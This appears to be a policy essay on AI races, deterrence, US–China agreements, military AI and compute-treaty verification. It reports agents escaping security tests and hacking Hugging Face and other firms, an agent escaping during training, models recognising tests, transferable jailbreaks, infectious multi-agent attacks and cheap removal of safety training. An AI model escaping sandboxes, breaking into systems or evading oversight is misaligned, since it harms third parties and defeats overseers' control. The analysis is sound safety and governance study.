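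Critics doubt that states could tell when to sabotage a rival's AI project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress in AI is gradual and hard to observe. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the start of fully automated AI research would come too late to serve as a red line. Hendrycks and his colleagues can reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. That is reasonable, but if MAIM relies on inspections, it starts to resemble the treaty it was supposed to make unnecessary.

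Sabotage may also achieve little. Proponents cite the Stuxnet worm, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced the machines. A lab that keeps copies of its model could recover from a spoiled training run in weeks or months. The delay has some value, but a rival would have to repeat the sabotage to prolong it.

There is little historical evidence that great powers carry out such threats against each other. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme, by sabotage or from the air. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, but it now has hundreds. Defenders of MAIM can answer that superintelligence would be far more threatening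 than a few early bombs.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, raises a problem that is harder to answer. If labs became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only a missile attack could stop them, which would make the standoff much more dangerous. Labs are already moving in that direction. The security work that delayed Anthropic's next model helps keep out saboteurs as well as thieves, and Hendrycks and his colleagues themselves want labs to protect their models from terrorists.

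MAIM also deters only leaders who believe in it. Little that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping said publicly in 2026 suggests they do. Trump has boasted of the American lead, and Xi has asked for cooperation.

### When both states would rather pause

Hendrycks and his colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues challenge the assumption that racing always serves a state's interest. Most of them work at KU Leuven, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* and so has a stake in the answer.

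In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that nobody can control the result. A state that pauses loses speed and removes that risk from its own project. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- the gap in capability between the two states
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing the race does no harm to 1 if the winner takes everything
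- the cost of losing control, which both states bear, compared with the gain from winning safely
- uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes it harder for the stronger state to be sure of winning

The model has four possible outcomes. In the first, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, both states race regardless of how great they think the danger is. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

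The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1). A cost of 2 means that the drop from defeat to losing control is twice the drop from victory to defeat. A state "well ahead" would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of losing control | States level | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
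| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Two evenly matched states must greatly fear disaster before either will pause alone. Pausing alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the chance of disaster only from 15% to about 12%, because its rival keeps racing. More uncertainty makes restraint easier. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, evenly matched states can sustain a joint pause when they put the harm of disaster at 0.8, rather than 1.6. Each will pause regardless of what the other does if it puts that harm above 2.2, rather than 8.9.

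*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every state's payoff whoever wins, so it cancels out and only the prize affects whether a state races. The two models differ mainly in whether a state makes disaster less likely by holding back. In the Leuven model it does, because a careful winner builds a safe AI. If the danger is the same whether a state races or pauses, fear of it gives no reason to pause.

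Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their two states choose once, agree on how bad losing control would be, and each act as a single decision-maker, which may not hold when a president faces an election. The outcome also depends on what leaders believe about the danger. The evidence that fear is rising consists of open letters, opinion polls and the safety measures governments took in 2023 and 2024, some of which Trump has since reversed.

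### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. According to the Chinese account of the talks, cited in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

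As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year and perhaps 18 months, which is more than most estimates, and said that a country in the lead does not open its technology to its rival.

By November the American aims were a little more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

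At Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. In the same interview, he said that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington regards its lead and chip limits as protection, but Beijing has threatened countermeasures, which is the security dilemma Jervis described.

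The Shenzhen understanding appears in none of the written statements that followed the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would apply or check the rule, or what counts as a major action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

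The incident channel is useful because it lets a state quickly explain an accident, which reduces the private information that Fearon blamed for wars. But it does not address the commitment problem, since neither country has promised to limit what it builds. Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Human control of weapons

The Shenzhen understanding builds on a narrower one. In November 2024 Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea have made no such commitment. The promise is easy to make, because a leader has no obvious reason to give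 up the decision to launch, and it doesn't stop AI from shaping the advice a leader acts on.

Talks on autonomous weapons concern smaller and far more frequent decisions. These weapons select and attack targets after a person switches them on, so the operator may not know exactly what they will hit or when, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A commander could comply with the Shenzhen understanding by personally ordering an attack, then let thousands of these weapons select the people they kill.

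Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a United Nations General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on a new agreement. A five-day conference of the treaty's members, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, agreed on a weaker step, giving a group of experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

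About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The American government had broken with Anthropic in February, partly over limits on AI weapons. The talks take place under a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The countries with the most to give up can therefore block rules that would restrain them, while battlefield use continues. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result significant because it keeps a binding treaty possible.

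### AI models in simulated crises

A person who keeps the final decision may still receive bad advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three AI models handle a crisis by having them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they would do, then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

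Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a smaller nuclear attack.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games and lost every game against the other two models. With one, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of games. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game to win, which a real leader should not do.

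Models look much less aggressive when they answer a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, nearly always a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a strike most often, 1.9% of the time.

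The two experiments count different things, which explains part of the contrast. A model with a 1.9% chance of choosing a strike each turn would choose one at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. But that is far below 64%, so the long contest probably made the models more aggressive.

Models' inconsistency may worry a military adviser more than their aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked models each question about escalation five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same history of an invented conflict and found that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked in Japanese than in English.

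Two governments that consult different models could also receive opposite advice about the race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister must decide whether to accept a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit.

### Near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which people can cite as evidence that rival states correct themselves. But *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and three colleagues at the think tank Chatham House, lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons were nearly used.

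On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alarm within minutes. The Air Force later corrected the fault by moving such tests to a separate site.

Others depended more on who was on duty. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had set off the alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered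 his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him. Other accounts describe a less dramatic episode.

We can't tell from the world's survival how much was due to safeguards and how much to luck. If each of the 13 cases had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all of them was 25%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 88%.

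Washington and Moscow learned from the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1963 they installed a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Both leaders had faced the danger themselves and survived it, which made it easier to learn from. The AI incident channel was set up before any comparable crisis, but governments may not use it seriously until one happens.

The officers in 1979 had independent evidence and a few minutes to check it. AI could provide better evidence, and a system trained on enough false alarms might have recognised the sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm and spared Petrov the decision. But AI also speeds up attacks, which leaves leaders less time to respond. Systems that learned from similar data may also make the same mistake, so a second AI would be a poor check on the first. A state can keep its radars and the people who read them separate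 from its AI advisers without its rival's agreement.

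## Do failures and corrections spread between labs, markets and states?

An army that buys AI from a private company depends on that company, and the company depends on its government's goodwill. C. Wright Mills thought that such ties between the economy, the state and the military left nobody independent enough to correct a mistake at the top. But ties can also spread corrections, as when one lab learns from another's accident. Two events in 2026, a dispute over military contracts and an escape from a test, are documented well enough to trace from one party to the next. Each connection may have passed on harm, passed on a correction, or broken.

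### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The agencies accepted these terms without complaint. The limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor change the model after delivering it.

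In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk, a category that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or to treat it as indispensable instead and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

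Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

The harm quickly spread well beyond the military. Within about a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and roughly ten other agencies had begun to stop using Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

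Anthropic's refusal was meant to restrain the Pentagon, but the correction did not spread to OpenAI. Galbraith had warned that a party has no leverage if the other side can easily replace it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

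Customers and employees then pushed back, and OpenAI, which had taken Anthropic's place, adopted one of Anthropic's two limits in some form. Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Within days, Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and added a clause against domestic surveillance of Americans. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Customers could push for the change because both companies had made their choices in public, which labs rarely do with safety decisions.

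The courts also provided a correction, but only a partial one. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, four weeks after Trump's order, and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She was not persuaded by the claim that the company was dangerous. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws.

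But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, rejecting the company's challenge. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The rest of the government may still buy Claude, but Pentagon contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government only had to win once to create this risk for contractors.

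Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration has urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

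Whether all this counts as harm or correction depends partly on who made the original mistake. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but may not supply the military with a vital tool and reserve control over lawful uses of it. This is a serious point because an elected government, unlike a software company, answers for its wars. It justifies buying from someone else, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do, but not Hegseth's order to every contractor, which punished companies that had no part in the dispute.

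Anthropic survived its conflict with the Pentagon comfortably. In March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's first announcement and left the vast majority of them unaffected. In November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering ever, while still claiming billions in lost business, according to Adevărul's Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The conflict did not stop investors from funding Anthropic, but a smaller lab without its growth might not have been able to refuse the Pentagon.

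The dispute may have had a longer-lasting effect abroad. Researchers at Chatham House describe governments that fear depending on American or Chinese AI and want their own. The researchers also cite the dispute as a warning to companies that work closely with armed forces. If more countries build their own AI, no single government can cut off everybody's supply. But this also adds competitors, which makes racing worse in most of the formal models of an AI race.

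### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

A correction spread first from OpenAI to its rivals. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. It found that its models had broken into three other organisations without anyone at the company noticing. Meta disclosed a similar break-in within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, and OpenAI reported another of its own.

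In these later cases, all three labs had hired the same testing company, Irregular, and a mistake in the setup of its tests gave the models internet access, according to Business Standard's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no connection. Irregular first spread one error to three competitors, then helped spread the remedy by telling Meta what had happened. It has promised to publish its advice on running such tests safely, which every lab could use.

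OpenAI seems to have disclosed only some of its failures. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, although it had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK, in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, cautions that the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims. If the claims are true, rivals could learn from only about a third of the failures.

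Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI over the hack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A small non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, brought the first lawsuit, as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The non-profit wants a court to bar OpenAI from letting its agents into other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

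California is asking for a similar order and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The order would matter far more than the penalties, which would total $400,000 if each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation. OpenAI earned that much in about five minutes at its reported third-quarter pace.

People inside the labs also spread the alarm through resignations, public warnings and Amodei's call for slower development. Of the ways the alarm spread, this came closest to affecting the pace of the race, because OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training afterwards, but it produced no limit that binds them both.

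The incident worried both Democrats and Republicans. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quotes the Democratic congressman Greg Casar calling for mandatory independent testing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. The White House responded with voluntary measures. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*, it discussed with the labs a cybersecurity testing framework that excluded models whose files anyone can download. In the September accord, the correction was a pledge with no penalty for breaking it.

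The European Union may go further than the American government. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the break-ins, including whether they had affected European organisations. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 6 December, however, it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The largest possible fine is 3% of yearly sales, which at the third-quarter rate would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $2 billion for Anthropic.

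European regulators have this power because the labs want to sell in Europe, so an American lab is subject to a government it can't lobby as easily as its own. Two things could still stop regulators from using that power. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests inside a lab, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a fine for careless testing could turn into a trade dispute.

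The responses arrived at very different speeds. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, after about five days:

| Response | Date | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 16 July | 3 |
| OpenAI admits that its agents did it | 21 July | 8 |
| First lawsuit, and the White House accord | 29 September | 78 |
| California sues | 16 November | 126 |
| EU opens formal proceedings, if it does | December or January | 146 or more |

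Companies told each other within days, while courts and governments took months. By the time anyone sued, OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra.

### When many systems run at once

In both events people could name the company responsible and ask it to change. This is harder when agents from many developers act on the same networks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which Lewis Hammond and colleagues wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research-funding charity, sorts the resulting failures into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with opposed goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude against everyone else. Any of these can happen when each agent does what its developer intended, so testing agents one at a time will miss them.

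A failure spread through stock markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales and American shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted trading in an important contract for five seconds. The exchange had adopted the rule for this halt beforehand, and it applied to all traders at once, so no trader had to choose to pause.

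In early 2026 many people connected their AI agents to Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post. The security company Wiz found that an unprotected database exposed the access keys of about 1.5 million agents, so a stranger could have posted as any of them and planted instructions for the others to read. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it, but that correction depended on a friendly researcher finding it before an attacker did.

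In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated a million agents chatting in random pairs and gave one agent a doctored image. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost every agent was infected and behaving harmfully. Each infected agent met one partner per round, so infections could at most double each round, and reaching all the agents would have taken at least 20 rounds.

All million agents ran the same model, which matters a great deal. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number *R*, the average number of others that each case infects. For agents that pass on a malicious instruction, one can write

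*R* = *c* × *q* × *v*,

where *c* is the number of agents that a compromised agent contacts, *v* is the share of them with the weakness, and *q* is the chance that an agent with the weakness obeys. Suppose *c* is 4 and *q* is 0.4. If every agent runs the same weak model, *R* is 1.6, and one case leads to about 110 new cases in the tenth generation. If half of the agents run a model without the weakness, *R* is 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after an average of five cases in total.

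The evidence is mixed on how much models from different labs share weaknesses. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, tested whether strings of nonsense text developed to make small open models answer harmful requests also worked on commercial models. The strings worked 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are long obsolete, but *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft researchers, found a more uniform fault in newer ones. In a simulated market where customers' agents bought from businesses' agents, every model tended to take the first offer it received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. A market full of such agents would reward fast replies whichever labs had made the agents.

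Variety can also make AI agents worse at coordinating. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two AI drivers that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. When they trained each driver on a different country's customs, the pair failed to coordinate about three-quarters of the time, while untrained copies of the same model rarely failed. Identical agents understand each other better, but different agents are less likely to share a weakness and fail together. A common standard for how agents signal their intentions would keep some of both advantages, because labs could still train their models differently.

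*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared ways of organising a team of agents across 180 configurations. Agents working separately and unchecked amplified errors 17.2-fold compared with a single agent. When a central agent directed the others and reviewed their work, the team still amplified errors 4.4-fold. This result favours central coordination, but it transfers badly to an industry because the central agent could see all the work and shared a goal with its team, whereas rival labs hide their work from each other.

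Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, add a different problem because nobody can recall every copy. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, and the model became unavailable worldwide. Nobody could do that to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack. When the company Runway deleted its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, other users kept sharing their copies. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of them from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023).

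Yet in July the open model was part of the remedy, because American models had refused the work. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said afterwards that defenders need nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes. Open copies defeat any correction that depends on recalling a model, but they make it easier to spread corrections that help victims defend themselves.

### The five claims against this record

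The interdependence argument starts from the claim that a few large decisions determine the outcome. The Pentagon dispute fits this claim, since two social media posts changed what about a dozen agencies could buy. The July break-ins fit it less well, because several began with a contractor's mistake that no chief executive is likely to have known about. A rule that covered only the top decisions might not have prevented those break-ins, though it could have required someone to check the tests.

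The labs made the same mistake in trusting one supplier to keep their models off the internet, much as the argument predicts. Their disagreement over military use was useful, because without it customers could not have rewarded Anthropic and embarrassed OpenAI.

A failure in one domain did spread to others. Trump's quarrel with one supplier affected hospitals' regulators and software companies within days. But the harm shrank because a judge suspended the order and the formal designation was narrower than the announcement. After the attack on Hugging Face, most of what spread was correction, through a set of embarrassing disclosures in July. Tight connections therefore spread whichever moves fastest, error or correction.

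The claim that those who need correcting control those who should correct them held up better in Washington than elsewhere. The labs signed an accord that carries no penalty, but state attorneys general, the courts and the European Commission acted without the labs' consent. In the Pentagon dispute, the government used its power against a critic. Mills would have been less surprised by this than people who see the state mainly as a check on the labs.

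Neither event did irreversible harm, so neither can show whether corrections will keep up with mistakes. In July the agents reached only five of Hugging Face's customer datasets. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. If an agent could do lasting damage in two hours, every response in the table above would come too late.

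## Can a limit on AI development be agreed and checked?

Courts and regulators took months to respond to the attack on Hugging Face. A limit agreed in advance wouldn't have to wait for an accident, but a lab or a country will keep to one only if it can tell whether its rivals are too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits like this several times during the Cold War, and nearly every country did for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Each time, the negotiators limited something that outsiders could check, which was often not what worried them most.

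### What earlier treaties limited

The nuclear powers began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. A test in the open air spreads radioactive dust that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, which is how the Americans discovered the first Soviet bomb in 1949. An underground test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviets would accept no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of that August therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. France and China didn't sign it. Fallout dropped sharply, but the arms race continued through underground tests, which make up about three-quarters of all nuclear tests to date.

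The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each and had far more warheads by the end of the decade. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, included a counting rule to address this. If a country had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten.

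The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few chemical companies made most of them, so governments could work out how much each country used from its production, imports and exports. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes. Countries that joined had to stop buying CFCs from countries that hadn't, and poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, money. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again. The ozone layer could withstand six years of undetected cheating, but cheating for that long would probably defeat a pause in AI development.

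All three agreements had what *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls low exposure, meaning that a party loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't. A few secret tests or hidden silos would barely have mattered between countries with thousands of warheads. A secret lead of a few months in AI could matter a great deal, so a limit on AI needs faster and more thorough checks than those treaties had. The treaties also pushed effort into whatever they left out, such as underground tests and extra warheads. A limit on computing power would also push labs towards better algorithms.

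### Chips and training runs

Very few companies can make AI chips, as was the case with CFCs, and this would help in enforcing a limit. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concluded that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

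Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a more determined search. Satellites can spot a data centre by its cooling equipment if it uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller data centres use the same air conditioning as hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide, and a determined government might conceal a much larger site.

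The danger from a hidden site depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Aaron Scher and his colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while other proposals would allow up to 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is reasonable for an H100. Newer chips are several times faster.

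| Chips at the hidden site | Chance of finding it | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very poor | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner conceals it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Good, even with some concealment | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ would therefore be fairly easy to enforce today, because anyone who broke it in secret would need a huge site or a lot of time. A limit of 10²⁴ would be very hard to enforce, which is why Scher's treaty would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Better algorithms also let labs reach the same ability with less computing, so the limit would have to keep falling, towards training runs too small to detect.

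Inspectors at a known data centre also have to learn what the chips are doing. They could rerun part of a training run to see whether it matches what the owner declared, or measure the site's power use and network traffic. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart judged that, with enough political will, countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon. But most of the methods in the paper would first need years of research. Switching the chips off and checking that they stay off needs no new science, but it stops any useful work they do.

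### Abilities and self-improvement

Anyone can test a model once its developer releases it, but by then the developer may have used it internally for months. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised rules that OpenAI had proposed for frontier developers because they said little about how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. It concluded that most of what would make such rules work doesn't exist yet.

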